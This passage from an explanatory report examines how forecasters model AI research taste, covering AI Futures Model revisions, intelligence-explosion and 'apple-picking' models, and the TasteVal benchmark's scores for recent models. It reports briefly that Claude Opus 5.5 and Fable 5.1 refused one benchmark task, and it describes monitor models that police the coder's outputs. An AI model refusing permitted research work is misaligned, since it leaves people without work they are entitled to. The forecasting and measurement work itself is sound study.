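Kwa also questioned the throughput formula at extreme values. The forecasters based the formula on guesses about human researchers who get ten times more compute or unlimited coding help. A superhuman researcher might learn to get the same information from smaller experiments, or coordinate many copies better than a company coordinates people. Lifland agreed that the model should ideally use different penalties for AI and human labor. Some of a superhuman researcher's gains, such as getting the same answer from a smaller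 experiment, could just as well count as taste, so they could again be counted twice.

The model also makes the simplifying assumption that AI taste depends only on effective compute. Researchers acquire taste largely by running experiments and seeing which ones work, and some of what they learn goes out of date as the field changes. If the same is true of AI, the model can't represent how an AI's taste might get worse for a while when its company suddenly enters an unfamiliar research area, even as effective compute rises.

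Kwa later built a simpler model, with deliberately conservative assumptions, that predicts very capable AI even without superhuman taste. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development in late 2032, and most simulations have research output 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. If Kwa is right, the taste parameters matter a lot for whether the takeoff takes one year or many, but much less for whether AI becomes extremely capable by the mid-2030s.

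### The August 2026 revision

The AI Futures Project revised its taste parameters in an update published on 16 August 2026, mainly because of an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, a new organization that tests AI research taste. According to Halstead, the evaluation's preliminary findings put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on tasks whose results can be checked.

Lifland raised his taste slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and his ratio between the top and median researchers from 3.7 to 4. Halstead, publishing his own parameters for the first time, chose 2.69 and 4.35. Kokotajlo left his at 3 and 4, since his slope was already higher than the others'. The last two columns of this table follow from the first two:

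| Forecaster | Slope, in standard deviations per year at the 2025 pace | Top-to-median ratio | Growth in AI taste per such year | Years from median to top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 times | 1.5 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 2.8 times | 1.3 |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 3.6 times | 1.1 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 | 3.8 times | 1.0 |

A wider human range makes AI taste grow faster in the model, because each standard deviation the AI gains is worth more. Lifland's two changes together raise the number of taste doublings per year by about 16%. If effective compute grew tenfold in 2025, his old parameters give an m of 0.39, his new ones give 0.45, and Kokotajlo's give 0.58. With β at 0.4, a taste-only singularity is just possible under Lifland's new values but not quite possible under his old ones.

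The same update made very fast takeoffs less likely in another way. The earlier version let every software improvement raise the AI's abilities immediately. In reality, many improvements take effect only when the company trains a new model with them. The August version simulates that training, so the loop between taste and software can't run much faster than the company can train new models.

The model's website also switched from showing effective compute to showing capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the model, a given percentage increase in effective compute always adds the same number of ECI points. The forecasters estimate that the index is currently growing by 15 points a year. If it grew at about that rate in 2025 too, Lifland's August parameters imply that AI taste roughly doubles with every 10 points. Using the ECI makes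 the slope easier to test, because researchers can compare the taste of released models with their ECI scores. Jaffe and Sherburn have since replaced the forecasters' guesses with TasteVal's measurements.

### The November 2026 update

The forecasters changed their dates again after METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive.

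Lifland and colleagues made two forecasts that depend on taste. The simpler one extends the recent growth of AI taste in a straight line, without assuming that automation will speed it up further. In that forecast, AI matches the best human researcher in July 2027, or in September 2027 with uncertainty in the parameters included. For the other forecast, they left the model unchanged but kept only the simulations in which AI's effect on the pace of progress matched the 1.7. The median date for a Superhuman AI researcher in those simulations was February 2027.

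The second forecast is earlier partly because AI's taste starts out better. In the median remaining simulation, AI already has the taste of a median researcher in September 2026 and has about 3.1 standard deviations left to gain. At twice the 2025 pace, that would take about eight months with Lifland's slope and six with Kokotajlo's, and further acceleration would shorten both. The predicted dates moved later when the forecasters also required the simulations to show a speedup of only 1.2 times in May 2026.

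The September figure is inferred from the pace of progress and is fairly weak evidence about taste. Under the averaging rule, an AI with median taste improves a company's average taste by only 12%, which accounts for at most a fifth of a 1.7-fold speedup. The rest has to come from higher throughput. If AI were slightly more useful for coding than the model assumes, its taste could be well below the median and the overall result would be the same. Lifland and colleagues looked into why their model had underestimated the acceleration but reached no strong conclusion.

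The 1.7 itself is also open to doubt. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) argues that more experiment compute probably drove some of the acceleration. Under the throughput formula, a company with about three and a half times as much experiment compute could do 1.7 times as much experimental work without AI help.

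All the forecasters nevertheless came to expect a Superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Their other simple extrapolations, based on measures such as how much more productive Anthropic's employees say AI makes them, gave dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters gave AI a 35% to 65% chance of surpassing top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, and that progress in other fields may depend on data that AI companies can't easily collect.

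### One taste for all research

The model uses a single taste variable for all of AI software research. ronbodkin splits taste in two to show how much depends on this choice. In his variant, researchers first test ideas in small experiments. One kind of taste determines how much of a small-scale gain survives when the company applies the idea at full scale. The other determines how well the measured gain reflects what the company wants, such as an AI model that works better in use.

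A company can train AI on the first kind because it eventually finds out whether a gain survived. It has much more trouble checking whether its measurements track the real goal, so ronbodkin assumes that the second kind of taste improves by only 0.5 standard deviations per year at the 2025 pace, compared with 3 for the first. In his variant, AI surpasses top human experts in February 2029. When he raises the second kind's slope to 3 and leaves coding, compute and the first kind unchanged, the date moves up 20 months to June 2027.

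Neither version has a taste variable for alignment research. A forecaster could add one with its own starting level, slope, and spread among human researchers, since the gap between the best and the median may not be fourfold in alignment. Better taste in capabilities research raises software efficiency, which improves the next AI's taste. Better taste in alignment research would mostly lack this feedback, because it produces more alignment work but does little to raise effective compute. In such a model, AI would therefore get better at alignment research mainly as a by-product of capabilities research, at a rate set by the new slope.

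## Other ways to represent judgment: extra copies, better labor or a ceiling

The AI Futures Model gives research taste its own variable, but most models of automated AI research don't. Some leave it out entirely. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and none of the 8 is taste. Kwa treats an AI's early research taste as an extension of the planning that goes into coding, and ignores taste's possible later effects. That is reasonable for predicting when AI will take over AI research, but the model can't be used to predict how fast progress would be after that, because superhuman taste could make research far more efficient.

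Other models represent judgment as extra researchers, better labor, or a limit on which discoveries an AI can make. The choice of representation can change a forecast as much as the numbers put into the model.

### Judgment as extra copies

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model a company that has fully automated AI research and gets no more computing power. Better software gives the company more research labor, which improves the software further. Davidson and Houlden measure software in parallel copies, so software doubles when the company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips. If an improvement makes the AI smarter instead of letting the company run more copies, they count it as the number of extra copies that would have sped up research by the same amount.

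Under their median assumptions, the pace of progress rises with the number of copies to the power 0.3, so doubling the pace takes ten times as many copies. An improvement in judgment that doubles the pace therefore counts as a tenfold increase in copies. By the same conversion, the 3.25-fold gap in taste from Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey would make one of the best researchers equivalent to about 50 median ones. This only requires the effect on the overall pace to be the same, even though 50 median researchers might never have the best researcher's ideas. It also requires the conversion rate to stay constant as the AI becomes far better than any human, which nobody has been able to check.

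The conversion matters a great deal to whether progress accelerates. In the model this depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Davidson and Houlden started from a study of computer vision by the research group Epoch AI and made five adjustments. The last column of this table shows what happens without the adjustment for smarter AI:

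| Step | *r* | *r* without the credit for smarter AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-vision training efficiency | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces a smarter AI | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 | 2 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | 1.5 |
| Researchers get no larger hardware to find new algorithms for | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 | 0.6 |

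The credit for smarter AI is a factor of 2 because each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of copies. The company can train a model with twice the effective compute, and Davidson and Houlden's figures imply that this smarter model is worth 1.5 doublings. It also needs less compute to run than a model trained the old way, which adds another half a doubling.

Each doubling of software initially takes about 3% less time than the one before if *r* is 1.2, and about 15% longer if *r* is 0.6. Davidson and Houlden checked what happens if they count only gains in the cost of running the AI, and got an *r* between 1 and 2. However, that check omits the last three adjustments in the table, which together would reduce *r* by about 70%, to between 0.3 and 0.6. So their conclusion that progress would probably accelerate, to which they give about 60%, depends heavily on how much a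 smarter AI is worth. Their evidence for this comes from toy machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5, but neither isolates research taste.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an earlier analysis by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, also has no separate term for taste. It compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort had to grow to achieve this, and finds that software probably improved faster. Both analyses start with an AI that can already do the whole job, from choosing research questions to running experiments, so they are of little use for describing an AI with many copies and poor taste.

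A forecaster who uses the conversion also has to check which throughput formula it goes into. In the AI Futures Model, unlimited coding labor speeds up research by a factor of about 15 at most. The model treats taste as a separate multiplier, so better taste can raise the speedup above that limit. If taste had been counted as labor, even perfect taste couldn't have done so. Davidson and Houlden avoid the problem because their formula puts no limit on what extra labor can achieve with fixed compute, but many researchers would find that assumption too generous.

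### Judgment as better labor

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, let capability increase the research a company gets from each unit of inference compute, meaning the computing power it uses to run AI models it has already trained:

effective AI researchers = inference compute × capability^γ

They define capability so that each ECI point multiplies the number of effective researchers by e^γ. Existing estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so a model that scores one point higher does 16% to 35% more research with the same compute. This resembles a taste multiplier because both multiply a quantity by a quality. But here the quality includes everything that makes a better model more useful, so fewer coding mistakes count in the same way as better choices of experiment.

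Cunningham and colleagues then ask how much an ECI point must add to a company's total research effort before AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips. They assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, because research staff, experiment compute and algorithmic efficiency have each grown about threefold a year. A 1% efficiency gain adds about 0.065 ECI points. If each ECI point adds 15.4% to research effort, that gain raises research effort by 1%, matching the initial increase. The threshold is therefore 0.154 per ECI point, and above it each round of improvement leads to a larger one.

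Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 0.09. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI coding agents were barely useful. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. They think even this is too high, because people overestimate productivity gains from AI and because labor is only one input to research. But it is also an average over more than a year, and they expect the figure to be rising. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 0.17, which is above the threshold.

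The formula also allows a second estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues don't calculate. In their model, an ECI point increases total research effort by γ times the share of research spending that goes to inference. With γ at 0.3, that share would have to be just over half to reach the threshold, but with γ at 0.15, even spending the whole budget on inference wouldn't quite reach it. AI companies don't publish the share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. It may not stay low, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A company could therefore cross the threshold mainly by running much more AI, without any improvement in the AI's taste.

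Cunningham and colleagues leave modeling taste to future work, but discuss how a lack of it could stop the acceleration. AI might get very good at improvements that are easy to measure and stay poor at finding major breakthroughs, a difference that a single measure of capability can't represent. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient, and further progress has to wait for people to improve the other process.

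### Judgment as reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, make such a limit the center of their model. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, though slowly. An AI picks quickly but can reach only a fraction λ of the apples, the ones that hang lowest:

apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

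Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on human and AI work, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. Spending on AI appears only in the first term, which covers the apples within the AI's reach. Running more copies makes that term shrink to zero sooner but doesn't change the second term. Better taste means a higher λ in this model, and adding copies can't substitute for it.

Cunningham and Shetty take much of their evidence from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. One human contributor invented Muon, a new method for adjusting a network during training. It cut the training time by 21%, and several AI companies have since adopted it. The AI contributions they describe saved about 1% each, for example by replacing slow loops with calls to a faster library. In a related project, Andrej Karpathy had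 an agent try about 700 changes over two days. About 20 worked and together made training about 11% faster, but they were mostly adjustments to existing settings. Cunningham and Shetty estimated in spring 2026, based on evidence like this, that an agent could advance a well-studied problem by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work, and that running it twice would not double the gain.

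In this model, AI could still improve itself without human help if each increase in its reach brought enough new improvements within range to increase its reach again. Cunningham and Shetty expect this to depend on the kind of research. Prompting methods are cheap to test, so they probably offer many low apples. Training methods may offer fewer, because finding out whether a change works at full scale is expensive.

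### The same first month and a different year

A multiplier and a ceiling can fit the same early results. Suppose a research problem has 100 useful findings left, and a human team finds 5% of the remaining ones each month. An AI workforce finds 10 in its first month, twice as many as the team. A forecaster using a multiplier would expect the AI to go on finding 10% of the remainder each month. But perhaps only 20 of the 100 findings are within the AI's reach, and it has just found half of them. If it keeps finding half of what remains within reach, the totals are:

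| Total findings after | Human team | AI with a multiplier | AI with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 months | 10 | 19 | 15 |
| 3 months | 14 | 27 | 18 |
| 6 months | 26 | 47 | 20 |
| 12 months | 46 | 72 | 20 |

With the ceiling, the human team overtakes the AI in the fifth month. Doubling the number of copies from the start would raise the twelve-month total under the multiplier from 72 to 92, but the total under the ceiling would still be 20.

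An AI with a ceiling is still worth using, because people would need a little over four months to make as much progress on their own. Once the AI reaches its ceiling, the human team goes on finding 5% of what is left each month, as before. The company gets a one-time jump, whereas a multiplier would speed up its research for as long as the AI kept working.

A better AI with a longer reach would bring another jump. Cunningham and Shetty point out that companies release new models so often that a series of jumps could look like steady acceleration. A multiplier that grows over time might therefore work fairly well for forecasts that span several generations of AI. The ceiling matters more to someone who wants to know what a thousand more copies of the current AI would add. Cunningham and Shetty think the AI Futures Model can't answer that question because it represents the state of software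 with one number, which doesn't show whether the easy improvements are already gone.

The simple version of the apple-picking model probably understates how much AI and people can achieve together. Once someone has invented a method like Muon, an AI can tune it, so human discoveries may keep bringing new findings within the AI's reach. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge this but leave it out of the model.

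### Testing whether more attempts help

A forecaster can choose between a multiplier and a ceiling by testing whether more mediocre attempts keep producing results on a given problem. For example, the forecaster can let an AI work until its progress slows, then start fresh copies from where it stopped. If the copies keep finding improvements, a multiplier is a reasonable description. If they find almost nothing while people working from the same point still make progress, the AI has hit a ceiling. The comparison with people is necessary because there may be few improvements left to find.

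METR (2026) made a similar comparison on the NanoGPT speedrun. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that people need about $2,500 of labor to cut training time by 1%. METR then had AI agents start from a record set in March 2026 and estimated the budget beyond which people would achieve more for the same money. That budget ranged from $0 to $3,000, depending on the model. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements before falling behind people.

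These results support representing judgment as a ceiling for the models METR tested, and the ceiling seems to rise with newer models. METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder. METR expects AI to eventually outperform people at any budget, and a ceiling below the human level would then be the wrong description.

NanoGPT is unusually well suited to this test because progress is steady and a training run takes less than two minutes. On a problem where progress comes from a breakthrough every few years, a month without results could mean that the AI is slow or that it will never succeed. A forecaster who can't tell which is true should do the calculation both ways. In the example above, the estimate for the year would then range from 20 to 72 findings.

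## Measuring taste on capabilities experiments: TasteVal

Until late 2026, forecasters based their estimates of research taste on surveys, their own guesses or the overall pace of AI progress. TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, measures experimental taste directly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead supported the design, so the benchmark isn't fully independent of the forecasts that now use it.

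### How a run works

The researcher model is given a problem, some data and a score to improve, and it describes one experiment at a time to a coder model. The coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it runs each experiment on a single H100 (a powerful AI chip). The researcher can search the web, monitor runs and cancel them, but it never sees the code.

The coder could distort the measurement by adding its own research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore instruct it to mark an experiment as failed if the description leaves out something important, and to report results without interpreting them. One monitoring model rejects descriptions that are too vague or that dictate code, and another checks the coder's reports for research advice. The coder isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

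Each run has 40 hours of GPU time and an overall limit of 120 hours. Only time when the GPU is working counts toward the 40 hours, so the researcher can stop to think without using them up. The coder scores each result on two sets of data and shows the researcher only one of the scores. The hidden score decides the final result, so a solution gains nothing from doing well on the other set by luck.

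Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks from scratch and keep them unpublished so that models can't learn the answers in training. The tasks include choosing training data, pretraining and fine-tuning language models, modeling human preferences, and making models resist adversarial prompts. The best achievable scores are far above the experts' scores, which leaves room to measure better models later.

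The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about their topic, then worked with the same coder and the same limits as the models. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models because the baseline is the best human attempt on each task, while each model's result is an average over six attempts. But the experts may have been less used to writing instructions for an AI. In the baseline runs, the monitor rejected 5.6 experiments per run, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the experts' rejected descriptions lacked details. Rejections used no GPU time and became much rarer as the runs went on.

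### The two multipliers

TasteVal's compute multiplier is the GPU time the expert baseline needs to reach a score, divided by the time the model needs.

Suppose the best expert on a task uses all 40 hours, and scores are scaled so that a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the expert's final solution gets 1. A model reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. Its compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2, because it matched the expert in half the GPU time. Its performance multiplier is 1.5, because that measure compares only the final scores.

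If a model finishes below the expert, its compute multiplier is the fraction of its GPU time that the expert needed to reach the model's final score. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts needed about 7% of its GPU time, or a little under three hours, to match it.

A direct comparison with the experts works only for models near their level. All models that finish below the expert's first result would get the same compute multiplier, and a model that beats the expert's final score would get no credit for the margin. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of three references is closest in release date: GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0. They convert the results to the human scale using models comparable with two of the references. So the figure for Opus 5.5 comes from a comparison with Opus 5.0 and depends on a conversion rate that can differ up to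 ninefold between tasks.

### What the models scored

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. These are some of the results:

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
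| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only one of these models whose whole interval lies above the expert baseline. It matched the experts in less than half the GPU time, at an average cost of $282 per run. An expert run cost $9,123, mostly salary, so a company could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times for the same money.

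The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks. If Jaffe and Sherburn had written tasks that were easier for AI, most of the models would have scored higher together, so they are more confident in the trend than in any single multiplier. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn scored every model on the remaining seven, Opus 5.5 got 2.25.

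Before December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14.0 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The change coincides with the release of GPT-5.2 and appears in most of the alternative analyses. Leaving out the two newest models weakens the evidence the most, but 82% of the resampled results still show a break. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, without a statistically significant change in pace.

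### Why only one of the trends accelerates

The two multipliers differ because research on a fixed problem gets harder as it goes on. The first few experiments usually bring larger gains than later ones for the same GPU time. Near the expert's final score, a slightly better researcher can therefore save many hours.

The scores fit this explanation. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the performance multiplier rose 2.4-fold and the compute multiplier about fourfold. From GPT-5 to Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose by a similar factor, 2.2, but the compute multiplier rose 19-fold. Similar improvements in the final result corresponded to far more computing time once the models were close to the experts.

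Some of the acceleration since December 2025, though probably not all of it, could therefore come from the shape of the tasks instead of a sudden improvement in the models. The most likely break in the performance trend falls on the same date, although it is not statistically significant. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of experiments from the benchmark, and prediction errors have fallen fairly steadily since GPT-4 Turbo.

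The compute multiplier is the better measure for a forecaster who wants to know how long human experts would have needed to get the same result. The AI Futures Model already includes a term for ideas becoming harder to find, so a taste estimate based on final scores would count that difficulty twice. The performance multiplier is more useful when the deadline and hardware are fixed and the question is how good the result will be. But its scale depends on each task's scoring rule. A performance multiplier of 1.14 means the model improved on the naive solution by 14% more than the expert did, but that extra improvement may be worth much more or much less than 14% in practice.

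### How the models do research

The researcher can't touch the code, which might make it perform worse than it otherwise would. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs itself. It got a compute multiplier of 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate coder, a difference well within the margin of error. This is reassuring, but they checked it only for Opus 4.8, which was also the coder. Another company's model might lose more by working through Claude.

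Newer models are better at making progress late in a run. GPT-5 improved its result after the first 30 GPU hours in 21% of its runs, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. Older models such as o1 often kept adjusting the settings of their first working solution. The limit on what an AI can achieve by itself on these tasks therefore seems to be rising.

Models can beat the experts overall, but they are still worse at telling a real improvement from chance, which is a basic part of interpreting results. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the experts with the strongest runs began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored single-run improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea partway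 through. The experts usually tested one change at a time.

Opus 5.0's compute multiplier rose with reasoning effort, from 0.58 at low effort to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version that had to keep thinking between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. On the six tasks used for this comparison, it was 1.38 times as efficient as Opus 5.0 at maximum effort and cost 53% more, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain. This version often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results and decided in advance what would make it stop an experiment. Opus 5.0 could evidently do both already, but did so less often by default.

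Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had new ideas. An AI labeler with web access sorted 540 final submissions into four classes:

- tuned versions of known recipes
- new combinations of known methods
- combinations in which at least one method had a structural change
- inventions, with at least one component that doesn't exist in the literature

None of the 540 was an invention, and neither were any of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs. The more efficient runs relied more on combinations and modified methods, while the weaker ones mostly tuned known recipes. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% were combinations and 8% modified a method. The result shows that people and models can score well on these problems in 40 GPU hours through skilled use of known methods, so it isn't evidence that people are more inventive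 than AI, and a high score is only weak evidence that a model could produce a breakthrough.

### Hiding the score

In the standard setup, the researcher can check its progress at any time against a score that closely matches the final one. But researchers at AI companies often have to invent their own measure of progress, and it may be a poor one. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the researcher got no validation data, no scores and no explanation of the scoring.

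With the score hidden, the compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 on these tasks fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models lost more than half of their efficiency. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks, but the two are similar in relative size. The experts in the baseline could see the score, which makes the comparison unfair to the models. Experts would probably have done worse without it too, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how Opus 5.0 compares with people under the same conditions.

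Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly. Choosing what to measure is a part of taste that the standard tasks hardly test, and it may matter a good deal in alignment research, which often lacks clean scores.

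### Putting the measurements into the AI Futures Model

Jaffe and Sherburn compared the compute multipliers with the models' ECI scores to get a taste slope for the AI Futures Model. Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points, with an interval from 3.1 to 8.8. Before that, it doubled every 15.7 points. Kokotajlo's August parameters imply a doubling about every 8 points.

When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced his figure with theirs, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from 2030.5 to 2028.9, and its chance of arriving before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. They call these results naive extrapolations instead of forecasts, and they make four assumptions:

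- Experimental taste improves as fast per ECI point in real AI research as it does on TasteVal.
- The rate since December 2025 continues for as long as the model runs.
- The parts of taste that TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate.
- Kokotajlo's August values are right for everything else.

The August values predate METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, so the size of the change matters more than the dates.

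The substitution also treats the compute multiplier as the model's taste variable, which is a different quantity. Taste in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also includes the choice of research directions. Doubling taste doubles research effort, but doubling experiment compute raises throughput by only about 57%, even when coding labor is abundant, because of diminishing returns.

A compute multiplier of 2 can therefore mean two things. If the company finishes the same work in half the time, research effort doubles, and the substitution is correct. If the multiplier has only the same effect as doubling the company's hardware, research effort rises by 57%, and a multiplier that doubles every 4.6 ECI points means that taste doubles about every 7. That estimate is close to Kokotajlo's earlier guess.

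The two meanings give different values of *m*, the number of taste doublings per doubling of effective compute. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. With β at 0.4, as in the earlier example, a taste-only singularity requires an *m* above 0.4:

| ECI points per doubling of the compute multiplier | *m* if it saves time | *m* if it only replaces hardware |
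|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (fast end of the interval) | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| 4.6 (best estimate since December 2025) | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 8.8 (slow end of the interval) | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 15.7 (before December 2025) | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Under either interpretation, taste improves fast enough for a singularity with the best estimate but not with the older rate. So whether the recent trend lasts matters more than how the forecaster converts the multiplier, and that trend covers less than a year.

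The first interpretation is closer to what TasteVal measures, because its experiments run one after another. But a company runs many experiments at once, and Epoch AI's *The future of AI* includes a July 2026 report arguing that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research. Jaffe and Sherburn think a multiplier for parallel compute would probably grow faster than theirs. That makes sense if matching a researcher who is twice as fast takes more than twice the hardware. Choosing a hundred experiments to run together may also require different judgment from choosing one at a time, and TasteVal doesn't test that judgment.

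### The effect on the self-sustaining threshold

TasteVal also affects the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, who put the gain in research effort per ECI point at about 9%, below their threshold of 15.4%. Jaffe and Sherburn add a benefit that their model leaves out, which is getting more from each experiment:

gain per ECI point = 0.151 × share of spending on experiments + γ × share of spending on AI researchers

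The 0.151 comes from a doubling every 4.6 points (ln 2 / 4.6). γ is the same return to AI quality as before, somewhere between 0.15 and 0.3.

If a company spends half its research budget on experiments and half on running AI researchers, and γ is 0.2, the gain is about 0.176, which is above the threshold of 0.154. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, progress would sustain itself for almost any division of the budget if γ is above about 0.21.

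This assumes that the company has completely automated its research and spends nothing on human researchers. If it instead splits its budget equally among people, experiments and AI researchers, the gain is only 0.117 with a γ of 0.2. Even with a γ of 0.3, the gain falls just short of the threshold. TasteVal therefore gives no reason to think that a company that still relies heavily on people has already passed the threshold.

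Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that γ doesn't already include experimental taste. This is doubtful, because γ is supposed to cover everything that makes a better model do more research. In practice, the estimates of γ come from two studies of how training and inference compute trade off, which used different tasks and generations of models. Cunningham and colleagues consider these estimates out of date. Nobody knows how much of the benefit of better experiments the estimates already include, and any overlap would make the estimated total gain too high.

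### How far the results carry over to real research

TasteVal's tasks are designed to be easy to check. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and involves little randomness, so the researcher soon learns whether an idea worked. Jaffe and Sherburn gave their own tasks an average of 7.5 on METR's 16-point scale of task messiness, compared with about 3.7 for METR's earlier set of tasks. TasteVal is therefore messier than many benchmarks, but it lacks some of the messy features that matter most in frontier research, such as an unclear goal.

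TasteVal also never tests a solution at a larger scale, so a model could score well with methods that only work on small problems. An idea that helps a small model trained on one chip may fail on a model trained on thousands of chips, and part of a good researcher's taste is predicting which ideas will still work at larger scale.

Other features probably make the models look worse than they are. Jaffe and Sherburn made only a limited effort to get the best performance out of them, and didn't try to match spending on the models to the cost of the experts. A company that could afford 32 runs of Opus 5.5 for the price of one expert could keep the best result, or have the model think more between experiments. This would raise performance, though nobody has measured how much 32 runs would add.

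Problem selection is the most important omission. Hall and Myers (2026) tested it in empirical political economy in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, comparing AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Although the field is different, we would expect this pattern if experimental taste were improving faster than the rest of research taste.

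Evidence from a second benchmark is less clear. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with what researchers published the following year. The AI proposals matched people's choices of broad direction but were far behind in their concrete approaches. Resemblance to later papers is only a rough measure of quality, since a good proposal might be one nobody else thought of. If the result is right, the AI's weakness may lie less in choosing an area than in finding a specific and promising approach to it.

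Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their forecasts are upper bounds if these other parts of taste are improving more slowly. A forecaster could allow for this by giving problem selection its own, slower rate of improvement. They would then need an estimate of how much of a project's value depends on the choice of problem, which TasteVal can't provide.

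## Cross-checking with other tests: predicting results, ranking ideas and inventing methods

TasteVal covers only one part of research taste, and all its problems come with a score to improve. Researchers have tested other parts by asking models to predict which idea will work, propose projects, pick the next step in an investigation or invent a method. None of these tests produces a taste multiplier, but AI does about as well as people on some and much worse on others. These differences help forecasters judge which kinds of research TasteVal's figures apply to.

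### Predicting which of two ideas will work

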